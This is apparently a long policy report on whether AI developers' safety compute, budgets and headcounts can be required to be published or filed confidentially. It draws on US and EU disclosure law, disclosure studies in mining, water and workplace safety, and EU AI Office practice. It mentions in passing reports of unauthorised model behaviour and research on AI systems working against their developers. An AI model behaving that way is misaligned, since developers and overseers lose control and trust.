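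By the same reasoning, a state could probably make a developer report last year's spending, the number of people on its payroll, and how many chip-hours it used last quarter, including those rented from a cloud company, since rented computing is much like purchased electricity. A duty to explain whether that effort was adequate for the dangers of future models would look much more like the climate-risk assessments.

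The safety share is harder to classify, because someone has to decide which projects count as safety. If a law listed activities, such as interpretability research and tests for dangerous abilities, and required companies to report the compute used on them, the answer would be close to a matter of fact. If the definition also covered political bias or offensive content, the law would run into the problem in *X Corp.*, because companies would have to sort their work into categories that are themselves disputed. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), another appeals court objected to a loaded label, ruling that the government could not make companies say that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". A report headed "compute used for the following activities" would be legally safer than a statement of how responsible the company was.

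The state would also need evidence for its purpose. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit accepted California's interest in informing investors. It did not accept the state's claim that it was preventing misleading statements, because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. A legislature that wanted to justify safety reporting as a response to exaggerated safety claims would have to document those claims.

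Neither *Sanchez* nor the xAI decision is a final judgment on the law in question. The *Sanchez* panel split 2–1, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports too. In his view, figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. Petitions for a rehearing were due by 23 November unless the court granted an extension.

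### What would a US agency have to release?

A developer could instead file its figures in confidence with a federal body such as CAISI. But under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a rival, can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and any privileged or confidential "commercial or financial" information that it obtained from a person or company.

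The trade secret part would rarely help a developer. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, two appeals courts have adopted a narrow definition for FOIA, which requires the information to be directly linked to how a company makes its products. A safety share or a headcount doesn't describe how a product is made, so the developer would normally have to rely on the second category and show that the figure was confidential and either commercial or financial.

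In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency can withhold commercial or financial information submitted voluntarily if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. This made confidentiality fairly easy to prove for voluntary submissions. The case concerned safety reports that a nonprofit consortium of nuclear utilities had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reports drew on candid comments from power plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The court's test would help a developer that shared its safety figures with CAISI by agreement.

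For information that companies had to submit, courts long applied a stricter test. The agency usually had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and in a 1983 case the Washington court counted only harm from competitors' use of the information, not from embarrassing publicity. The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case in which a newspaper had requested the amount each grocery store received from the federal food stamp programme. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), such data are confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps them private and the government has promised to keep them private.

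Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, which he thought meant more than embarrassment. The majority rejected that requirement, so a developer with an embarrassingly low safety share can meet the test for confidentiality as easily as one whose figure would reveal a training run.

The majority did not decide whether a promise of secrecy is essential. Justice Department guidance doesn't currently require one at the time of submission, according to CM Trade Law's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019). But the owner must keep the information private, which gives companies a reason not to publish it. A company that regularly publishes its safety share would struggle to claim that the same kind of figure is confidential when it files one with an agency.

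### The fight over contractors' headcounts

The remaining question is whether a figure is commercial or financial. The best evidence comes from a long dispute over the EEO-1, an annual report in which large US employers give the number of employees in each of ten job categories, such as professionals and technicians, broken down by sex and by race or ethnicity. The Department of Labor used these reports to check whether federal contractors complied with antidiscrimination rules. A report on safety staff would contain similar numbers.

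The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, has sought these reports since 2018. Mondaq's *OFCCP Poised To Produce Contractors' EEO-1 Data Following Losses In Litigation* says that the Center won a case in 2019 over a small number of contractors. The Center then asked for the company-wide reports of all federal contractors for 2016 to 2020. The department gave the contractors a chance to object, released the reports of those that did not, and withheld the rest under Exemption 4. The Center sued in November 2022.

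Thousands of contractors objected, so the trial judge told the department to choose six as test cases, which let it pick the examples that suited it best. Five took part, including a security company, a demolition firm and a hospital system. The department argued that the headcounts were commercial because they showed how much each company could produce and how profitably. Its clearest example was Allied Universal, the largest supplier of security guards in the country. Allied sells guards' time by the hour, so the amount it can supply depends directly on how many guards it employs.

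The department still lost. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled that information is commercial only if someone made it to be sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Johnstone (2025) reasoned in the court's opinion, *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, that the number of guards is only one of several factors that affect Allied's sales. The reports did not include the guards' schedules, wages or places of work, and indirect evidence from several years was no more direct than evidence from one year. The department also argued that diversity helps companies recruit staff and win customers, but the court found that link too indirect as well.

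The trial judge had ordered disclosure because he thought it would not harm the contractors competitively. Johnstone reached the same result but rejected this reason, because competitive harm is neither necessary nor sufficient to make information commercial. A developer could therefore prove that publishing its safety headcount would help recruiters poach its staff and still fail to show that the headcount is commercial.

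The ruling weakens the case of a developer that wants to keep its safety headcount private. If the number of guards at a company that sells guards' time is not commercial, the number of researchers studying a model's behaviour is even less likely to be, because their work is further removed from sales. The developer's best response would be detailed evidence that safety staff limit how many models it can release or how much it can charge for them.

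The government chose not to seek a rehearing, and the decision became final on 29 December 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In*). In its final letter to the Center's reporter, the Department of Labor (2026) said it had released 19 reports from the five test companies on 11 February and was now releasing another 16,771 from 4,761 other contractors. (The court's opinion gives different totals, 16,755 reports and 4,141 contractors.) The trial court still has to settle legal fees and decide whether the department properly withheld the reports of hundreds of organisations it had found were not contractors.

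The decision has limits that matter for safety figures. The court relied on the evidence about the test companies, so better evidence could produce a different result. The department never argued that the reports were "financial", which would be the obvious argument for withholding a budget. Contractors had raised other objections, including employees' privacy and a statute that restricts what agencies can do with EEO-1 data, but the department relied on Exemption 4 alone. A developer that files in confidence would likewise depend on an agency's willingness to defend the developer's secrets, though it could also try to sue to stop a release.

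Courts elsewhere might also disagree. The Justice Department's guide cites a 2003 decision in which the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states protected information about workers' employment and wages. The appeals court in Washington has treated records as commercial when the company that submitted them had a commercial interest in them, but it ruled in 2023 that the commercial consequences of disclosure do not by themselves make records commercial. Because FOIA lets people sue in Washington or where they live, a journalist in San Francisco could choose the Ninth Circuit.

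The Washington courts may soon have to consider the same kind of report. In June 2026 the nonprofit As You Sow sued there for contractors' reports from 2021 and 2022. National Law Review's *FOIA Suit Seeks EEO-1 Data the EEOC Wants to Stop Collecting* (2026) points out that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may persuade that court, although its decision is not binding there. According to Olson and Savage's *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026), the Trump administration is trying to abolish the reports. That would stop new filings, but the government would still hold the old ones.

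Even if information meets the terms of Exemption 4, an agency may have to show that it foresees harm from releasing it. Congress added this requirement in 2016, with an exception where another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm is to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority. It may therefore remove the need to show harm, but Johnstone left that question open.

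### What would the EU AI Office have to release?

A developer that files with the EU AI Office gets a more explicit promise of confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, so a developer could object to a demand for figures the office did not need.

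Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so it does not make every filing secret. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and companies registered in the EU a right of access to the Commission's documents. The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission must release the rest.

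The Commission normally has to explain how disclosure would harm the protected interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. For some files, such as those in merger and cartel cases, EU courts have let it presume harm without examining each document. In *PTC Therapeutics International v. EMA* (2020), they refused to apply that presumption to clinical study reports, so a drug company had to identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain why. A requester would struggle to obtain even an old headcount if courts treated safety filings like merger files, but the developer would have to justify withholding each figure if they treated the filings like clinical reports.

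The public-interest override is hard to use because EU courts expect requesters to show why the particular information should be public, and a general appeal to transparency is usually not enough. Legislators have made an exception for information about emissions into the environment, where the law generally presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure. In *Hautala v. EFSA* (2019), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, relied on that rule when it annulled a refusal to release studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. No equivalent rule covers AI, so a requester would have to explain why people outside the AI Office need a developer's safety share, and the Commission could reply that the office already supervises the company on their behalf.

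Budgets have some extra protection. The EU's founding treaties require officials to keep professional secrets, and specifically mention information about companies' "cost components". A detailed safety budget would probably fit that description, but a headcount without salaries would fit it much less well.

### How strong is the protection for each figure?

The table gives the likeliest outcome for each figure if a developer had not already published it.

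| Figure | Could a US state order publication? | Could a requester get it from a US agency? | Could a requester get it from the EU AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly safety share of research compute | Probably, with a factual definition of safety | Uncertain | Possibly |
| Total safety budget | Probably | Probably not | Probably not while it is recent |
| Safety headcount | Probably | Probably in the Ninth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | Possibly |
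| Chip counts, supplier prices and project details | Uncertain, with the strongest claim to compensation | Probably not | Probably not |

The total budget is well protected from FOIA requests because it is financial in the ordinary sense, so a developer could avoid the argument that defeated the Department of Labor. Chip counts and supplier prices resemble the inventories and contract terms that courts already treat as commercial. Protection is less certain for project details, particularly for safety research that never becomes part of a product.

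Legal protection is hardest to predict for the safety share, because it could depend on what the share measures. A share of spending looks like financial information, while a share of staff looks like the job categories in the EEO-1. A share of compute falls between the two, because the chips are a purchased input but a percentage reveals neither their number nor their price.

These are all predictions based on how the law treats other kinds of information, because no court appears to have ruled on a figure for AI safety resources. The Supreme Court has not decided whether selling an AI model is enough of a benefit to justify taking a trade secret in return. EU courts have not decided whether the presumption of harm that protects merger files also covers filings under the AI Act.

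Congress could remove much of the uncertainty about confidential filings by stating in a reporting law which figures an agency must withhold. FOIA's Exemption 3 allows withholding under such provisions, but a statute passed since 2009 must cite the exemption. The same law could require publication of the yearly share and headcount while keeping supplier prices and project details secret. The agency and the developer would then not have to guess which figures a court would order the agency to release.

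## What does publication add if a regulator already has the figures?

A regulator that received accurate safety figures from every frontier developer each quarter would learn nothing new if the figures were also published. Publishing them would help only if somebody else did something the regulator could not or would not do, such as resigning from a company, refusing to invest in it or voting for a stricter law.

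A figure on safety resources can influence a developer only if someone outside its management learns the figure, can compare it with another, cares about the difference, and can act in a way the developer would notice. Publication guarantees only the first of these conditions. It makes comparison possible if several developers publish figures that use the same definition. Whether anyone cares and can act depends on who reads the figures.

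### Who would act on a published figure?

Investors have the most direct power over developers, who need enormous sums to buy compute, but until recently investors had trouble learning much about them. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies do, because a 2012 law lets private companies raise vast sums without public filings. A planned share sale changes that for Anthropic, although its draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research.

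Many investors may not care about a published safety figure. Strauss and O'Reilly would have companies report whatever matters to their operations, customers and earnings. A low share of resources devoted to safety meets that test only if investors expect it to lead to lawsuits, failures or lost sales. Otherwise they may see it as good cost control.

Publication probably adds more for staff than for any other group. They are more likely to care about the figures, and they can leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Ghaffary reports that his departure added to public anxiety about AI. Employees can't easily compare companies, though. A safety researcher knows how long her own team waits for chips, but she probably doesn't know the company's total, and she certainly doesn't know a rival's. She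 would not learn either figure from a confidential filing.

Many customers could switch to another model within days, but a developer's safety share gives them little reason to. Someone who wants help writing software gets much the same product whether the developer devotes 2% or 10% of its research compute to safety, and the accidents that safety research is meant to prevent would mostly hurt other people. Large buyers such as government departments may be an exception, since they could make a minimum share a condition of a contract.

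Journalists rarely punish a company themselves, but most other readers would hear of the figure through them. Journalists struggle most with comparing figures, because they have little time to check what total each percentage is based on.

Legislators could do more than anyone else, and they need publication less because they can question a regulator or summon an executive. Acting is harder for them, since a law takes a long time to pass and needs a majority. Publishing the figures would help them mainly by giving voters something specific to ask about.

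Rival developers would understand the figures best and could respond fastest, but they might respond by cutting their own safety resources. A company that devotes 10% of its resources to safety may decide that it can do with less if it learns that its competitors devote only 4%. If five companies with shares of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2% all moved to the average of 6%, the top two would cut a total of six percentage points and the bottom two would add six, so the average would not rise.

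### If the regulator does nothing

The case for giving the figures to readers such as employees and investors is stronger if the regulator is weak. The regulator may lack the legal power to act on the figures, whereas employees and investors don't need legal power to respond. Neither the US nor the EU requires developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety, so a regulator could not fine a developer for devoting only 1% of its research compute to it. The EU AI Office could at least ask how the developer meets its duty to reduce serious risks, but a safety institute that relies on developers' cooperation could do little more than complain.

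A regulator, or the government it works for, may also be unwilling to act. Ghaffary reports that after Amodei called for regulation in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* treats it as very uncertain whether the industry will face anything other than self-regulation. Under such a government, a confidential filing with a federal agency might have no effect.

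A government that opposes regulation is also unlikely to order publication. But several US states already require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and a state could add figures on their safety resources to those requirements even if the federal government did nothing.

Publication would also let people judge the regulator. If a developer's safety share fell for a year and the regulator took no interest, voters and legislators could ask why. They would not know about the fall if the figures were filed confidentially.

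Publication is still not a good replacement for a regulator with real powers, because an angry public can embarrass a company but cannot inspect it or order it to stop. Anthropic supported the state laws, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it argues that AI is advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and governments need to do more.

### Three industries where the authorities already knew

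Researchers have measured what publicity adds in mining, water supply and workplace safety, where an authority already held the records.

The mining study comes closest to isolating the effect of attention. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to include their serious safety violations in their financial reports. The federal mine safety agency had posted the same records on its website since 2000.

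*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade. They had also responded similarly to a 2006 mine safety law that applied to both and was passed after similar accidents, so public anger about the disaster is unlikely to explain the difference.

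Anyone could already look up the violations in the agency's database, but it listed them mine by mine, and few people visited the site. The financial reports added up the violations for each company and gave the totals to its shareholders. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in the company, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Both reactions were stronger than when a citation appeared only on the agency's website.

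This should reassure people who doubt that investors care about safety, though a fall of 0.41% is small. It also suggests that a safety figure in an annual report would have more effect than the same figure in a blog post. But the improvement in safety came with lower productivity at the covered coal mines, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Because the records were already public, the study measures the effect of making public figures more prominent. Releasing secret figures could have a larger or smaller effect.

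A 1996 law made US water suppliers report to their customers each year on water quality, including any violations. Suppliers already had to report violations to their state. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that served at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The policy reduced total violations at the large suppliers by 30 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. Violations were already fairly rare, at about one every two years for a large supplier.

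*Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, the two researchers' summary of this work, suggests that suppliers feared a political response from their customers. Lost sales seemed an unlikely cause because households could hardly switch suppliers, and new information seemed unlikely because the suppliers already knew about their own violations.

A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), gave them reason to doubt this. It used data on more than 46,000 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by about a third, and the reduction lasted at least four years. But mailing the reports had no reliable extra effect over less direct methods, such as printing them in a local newspaper. The effect also did not vary with customers' income or political affiliation,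 although one might expect suppliers to fear some communities more than others. The researchers now think it more likely that measuring and reporting led suppliers to improve their own processes, though they had no data to test this directly.

If they are right, a confidential filing could produce some of the same benefit. A developer that has never separated its safety compute from the rest would have to do so for the regulator, and the result might surprise its managers. But the water suppliers had been reporting violations to their states for years before the 1996 law, and violations still fell when the suppliers began reporting to customers. The study therefore weakens the case for publication but doesn't show that reporting only to the authorities would work as well.

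The largest effects of publication come from workplace safety. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not tell employers about the threshold. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) therefore compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, which were otherwise similar but got much less publicity.

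He found that a press release about one workplace reduced violations by 73% at others in the same sector within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Injuries also fell. For comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48%.

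Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. His 2017 draft estimated 40 or more, so the equivalent number of inspections is less certain than the finding that publicity worked. Either number is substantial for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspected less than 1% of US workplaces in 2016.

However, the draft also reports that employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. In a 2022 presentation, Johnson added that the effect was larger in places with strong local newspapers. Both results fit the idea that publication works through workers, who had to hear about the violations and then have enough bargaining power to demand something better. Few AI researchers have a union, but they have a different kind of bargaining power because their skills are scarce and rival companies are eager to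 hire them.

### Is a low safety share like a violation?

These studies show that publicity can change companies' behaviour even when the authorities already know the facts. But the studies concern violations and injuries, and a similar result is less likely for a safety share because of how it differs from both.

A violation means that a company has broken a rule, so fewer violations are better. But no rule sets the share of resources that a developer should devote to safety. A developer with a 4% share might have found effective methods that need fewer resources, while one with 10% might be struggling with a more dangerous model. Readers could reasonably worry about a very low share or a sudden fall, but they could not assume that every difference between companies shows that one is less responsible.

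The safety share also measures a company's inputs rather than outcomes such as injuries. In mining, injuries fell along with citations, so the published number and actual safety improved together. Nobody has yet shown that a higher safety share leads to fewer AI accidents. The mining equivalent of the share would be a company's spending on ventilation, which could rise because the company had made its mines safer or because it had paid more for the same fans.

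Pressure to improve the number could make this worse. A developer that wanted to raise its safety share from 6% to 8% could do more safety research, but it could also move a few doubtful projects into the safety category or run safety experiments with more chips than they needed. Baker and colleagues could not rule out that some water suppliers timed their samples to avoid finding a violation, which earlier research had observed. But suppliers could not decide what counted as bacteria in the way a developer can decide what counts as safety research.

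The people at risk also differ. Miners, factory workers and households faced the danger directly, and many lived near the company responsible. The risks from advanced AI are spread over everyone, including people who have never heard of the developer, so few individuals have a strong reason to study its accounts.

For these reasons, it would be a mistake to apply the percentages from these studies to AI. The studies make it plausible that publication would lead developers to raise the published figure, but they are much weaker evidence that it would make their models safer. Researchers will also struggle to produce better evidence, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare.

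Incident reports would resemble a violation notice more closely. According to Soni, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six. Readers could judge a developer's safety share better if they also had a list of what had gone wrong. But incident reports depend on the company's willingness to look for problems, and a developer with poor monitoring could have a very short list.

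### Would the public misread the figures?

Developers can object that outsiders will draw false conclusions from technical figures. For example, Anthropic reported two percentages in its September release, and three news reports interpreted them in three ways.

| Report | Meaning of the 6% | Meaning of the 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Soni, for Reuters | Safety work's share of AI research compute | Safety work's share of the compute for research that AI itself carried out |
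| Ghaffary, for Bloomberg | Low end of the share of all computing resources that went to "safety monitoring" | High end of that share |
| EconoTimes | Safety work's share of AI research compute | Share of all AI research compute that went to AI-driven research |

Soni's version is the accurate one. The Bloomberg version combined two separate measurements into a range of "6 to 12%" and applied it to all of the company's computing resources. If safety work used about 4% of that total, a reader who remembered the top of the range would have overestimated the company's safety compute threefold. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks after Soni's, so an accurate report from a major news agency did not prevent the later mistake.

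Professional reporters made these errors, and ordinary readers would presumably do no better. But Anthropic made them more likely by publishing two percentages with different denominators in a field with no standard names for either. A reporting rule could require one headline figure with a fixed name and denominator, shown next to the previous period's figure. Reporters would then not have two different measures to turn into a range, and readers would soon learn what the figure meant, as they have with unemployment rates.

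Financial reporting works roughly this way. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain policy questions, contrasts it with corporate social responsibility reports. Accounting standards help investors interpret a company's accounts, while critics call the competing recommendations for social responsibility reports an "alphabet soup". Mandatory standards can make these reports easier to compare, and are more likely to change what companies do if someone enforces them.

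A standard definition would not prevent every misunderstanding. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, included Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs relatively little compute, but Bloomberg's report did not. A rule could require developers to publish the caveat beside the number, but reporters could still leave it out.

If only regulators had the figures, the public would still form opinions about developers' safety effort, but from worse evidence. For example, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected the titles and dates of developers' research publications, used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate how likely each was to be about safety, and plotted the safety share over time. The post warns against using the results to compare Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's publications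 came from an index of papers, while the other companies' came from their own websites, where they choose what to feature. The analysis also leaves out any work that companies keep private. Anthropic's 6% is easy to misread, but it is better evidence of how Anthropic uses its compute than an analysis of publications like this one.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar shortage of evidence about how far AI has automated AI research. According to its *When AI Builds AI*, outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Publication also lets other people find mistakes. Anyone who reads Soni's report next to Bloomberg's can see that they disagree and check Anthropic's own post. If an official misread a confidential filing, only the company could notice, and it might not want to correct an error in its favour.

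### How much should companies publish?

The AI Futures Project argues for the most openness, as part of a plan in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Its "total research transparency" would make almost all frontier AI research public, including algorithms, code, documentation, experiments and training runs. The model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside the data centres. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out. Members of the public could buy computing time there to run their own experiments on the latest models.

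The project argues mainly that publication would improve regulation. Officials who must decide whether a model is safe need technical advice, and if the evidence is secret, the only experts who have seen it work for the companies that the officials regulate. Showing it to academics and rival developers would help, since rivals have an incentive to point out one another's mistakes. But the rivals would share an interest in resisting rules for the whole industry, and the government might choose the wrong academics. If the evidence were public, anyone could find a flaw and show it to everyone else. Courts and legislators could also check whether the regulator was treating companies fairly.

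The project concedes a serious cost to security. Secret AI projects could use the published research without obeying the agreement. As a very rough guess, the project expects about 67% of algorithmic progress to leak under total transparency. That compares with 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and auditors released redacted reports, and 14% if the people inside could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. It accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It also admits that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad if they had no way to hide the results. (Companies may be franker with a regulator that keeps their secrets, which is a separate argument for confidential filing.)

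Publishing a safety share would almost entirely avoid this drawback, because nobody can build a model from a percentage, but it would also bring little of the benefit. Outside experts may discover that a safety test was flawed if they can see the data behind it, but they can do little with a figure like "6%" except ask for more information. The project's argument therefore supports publishing the definitions and categories behind a safety share more than publishing the share alone.

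Lifland writes for the same organisation but ranks verification above publication because he wants to enforce a limit on AI research. A secret figure that auditors had checked would be more useful to an enforcer than a published figure that nobody had checked. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that some measures of AI research could be too sensitive to share with anyone except governments or auditors.

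But developers have not yet agreed to such a limit, and Lifland's post gives public disclosure a larger role in its account of how they might. Until a limit exists, a regulator with accurate figures has no rule to enforce. Those figures can still lead officials to want a limit, but publishing them can also persuade employees, investors and voters. Publication therefore matters most before there are binding rules. Verification becomes essential once a company could gain by breaking those rules.

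Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to guard against AI systems that might work against their developers. Its post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish a different kind of document, a risk report, which would bring together all the significant evidence about the danger of a catastrophe now or in the near future. The report would cover incidents, the company's record of keeping its safety commitments, employees' views of the risks, and areas where the evidence was too thin to rule a danger out.

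A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The post recommends risk reports instead, because researchers who have to argue for a conclusion may stop looking for evidence against it. Companies could redact valuable intellectual property from the reports under a published policy, mainly where it has little bearing on risk. Outside reviewers with no conflict of interest would comment publicly on whether the redactions removed important evidence.

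By this standard, a company should publish the share of its resources that goes to safety only if the figure helps people estimate risk. It barely does so alone, but it is more useful alongside other evidence. If a company had promised a team a fifth of its compute, as OpenAI did in 2023, a report on its commitments would have to cover how much the team received. If a monitoring system had missed an incident because its operators were short of chips, the safety budget would be part of the explanation. If the reviewers thought the risk was rising, a falling safety share would be a reason to doubt the company's promises to deal with it.

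A risk report would therefore be a better place for these figures than a separate announcement. But the post acknowledges that detailed reports with outside review would be somewhat expensive and complex, and suggests that companies start with trial versions. A developer that already records how it uses its compute could publish the share it uses for safety much sooner, and readers would have figures from several periods to compare by the time the first full report appeared.

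## How would confidential reporting to a regulator work?

No government appears to require developers to report figures on their safety resources regularly. But authorities in Europe and the United States already collect other confidential documents from developers, and these figures could be submitted through the same channels.

### What a filing would contain

Suppose a developer files its figures with a regulator every quarter. Its finance, personnel and computing staff would compile them, a senior executive would sign them, and the company would upload them to the regulator's secure system. Because rivals would not see the filing, the company could include figures that would reveal its plans if published together.

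| Part of the filing | Example | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 500,000 research chips, including 30,000 for safety | Whether safety work grew or shrank |
| Shares | 6% of research compute, 4% of all compute | How safety compares with other uses |
| Staff by function | 60 people on alignment, 40 on interpretability, 50 on tests for dangerous abilities, 200 on security | Whether a rise in "safety staff" is mostly a rise in security staff |
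| Methods | The rule for projects that serve safety and capabilities equally, and the compute they used | How far the share depends on the company's own definitions |

Officials could use the absolute amounts in a confidential report to tell whether a developer's safety share fell because it did less safety work or only because it had more chips for research. Since the report would also explain the developer's counting methods, officials could apply the same rule to every developer's projects that are only partly about safety, then compare the results.

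The filing could leave out supplier prices and individual salaries. Officials don't need these figures to judge how much safety work a company does, and a leak would help a rival a great deal.

After reading the filing, an official might ask which teams had lost chips, whether the loss was temporary, or why the company had counted a certain project as safety. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have set deadlines for this kind of exchange. Companies planning to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have notified the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-ups.

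The bureau mainly wanted to know about training, security and test results. It also sought information about companies' "cybersecurity resources and practices", according to a passage quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025), which comes close to asking about safety resources. The proposal rested on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists as "since-rescinded". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bureau never made the rule final.

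### What the EU AI Office can ask for

The EU has the most developed channel. Independent experts drafted its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

Signatories with the most capable models send the AI Office two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. A Model Report, normally due by the time a model goes on sale, explains how the company applied the framework to that model. The office receives both without the cuts that companies may make in their published summaries.

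The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories to the code must decide who oversees severe risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must describe this division in their framework and give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money, computing power, and access to information.

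That list covers all three kinds of safety resources, but the code only requires the resources to be suitable and doesn't require a figure. It also concerns only the people with those responsibilities, so an interpretability researcher with no role in managing a current model's risks might not count.

The office can demand more information than the code requires companies to send. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask providers for documents and any other information it needs to check their compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

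The office could therefore probably demand some resource figures, because it would struggle to judge whether a signatory gave its risk managers appropriate resources without knowing how many people and how much money and compute they have. It would have a weaker case for demanding a figure covering all safety research, because a company could object that long-term alignment work has little to do with its legal duties. Article 91 also only lets the office request information for a stated purpose. It doesn't create a standing duty to file every quarter.

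The office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it used them the same month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Mondaq reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. (Arab48 describes the replies from more than 30 companies as being about safety and security, so the accounts differ on who received which questions.)

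Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, the AI Act's rules let a company ignore a simple request. But if the provider of a general-purpose model does not comply with a request under Article 91, the Commission can fine it. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so few companies would treat a reply as optional.

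If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Commission can eventually require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, but it would have to show that the provider had failed to manage a risk, and a low share of resources devoted to safety would be only part of the evidence.

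The public accounts of the August requests mention no questions about budgets, headcounts or compute. The office could add such questions to its next round without a change in the law, at least for the people who manage severe risks.

### Agreements in Britain and Washington, a statute in California

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand information from a developer. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first such agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. Laws on official secrecy and freedom of information affect what the two bodies may do with a document once they have it. But the company decides whether to give them one, and it could share its safety budget this quarter and refuse next quarter.

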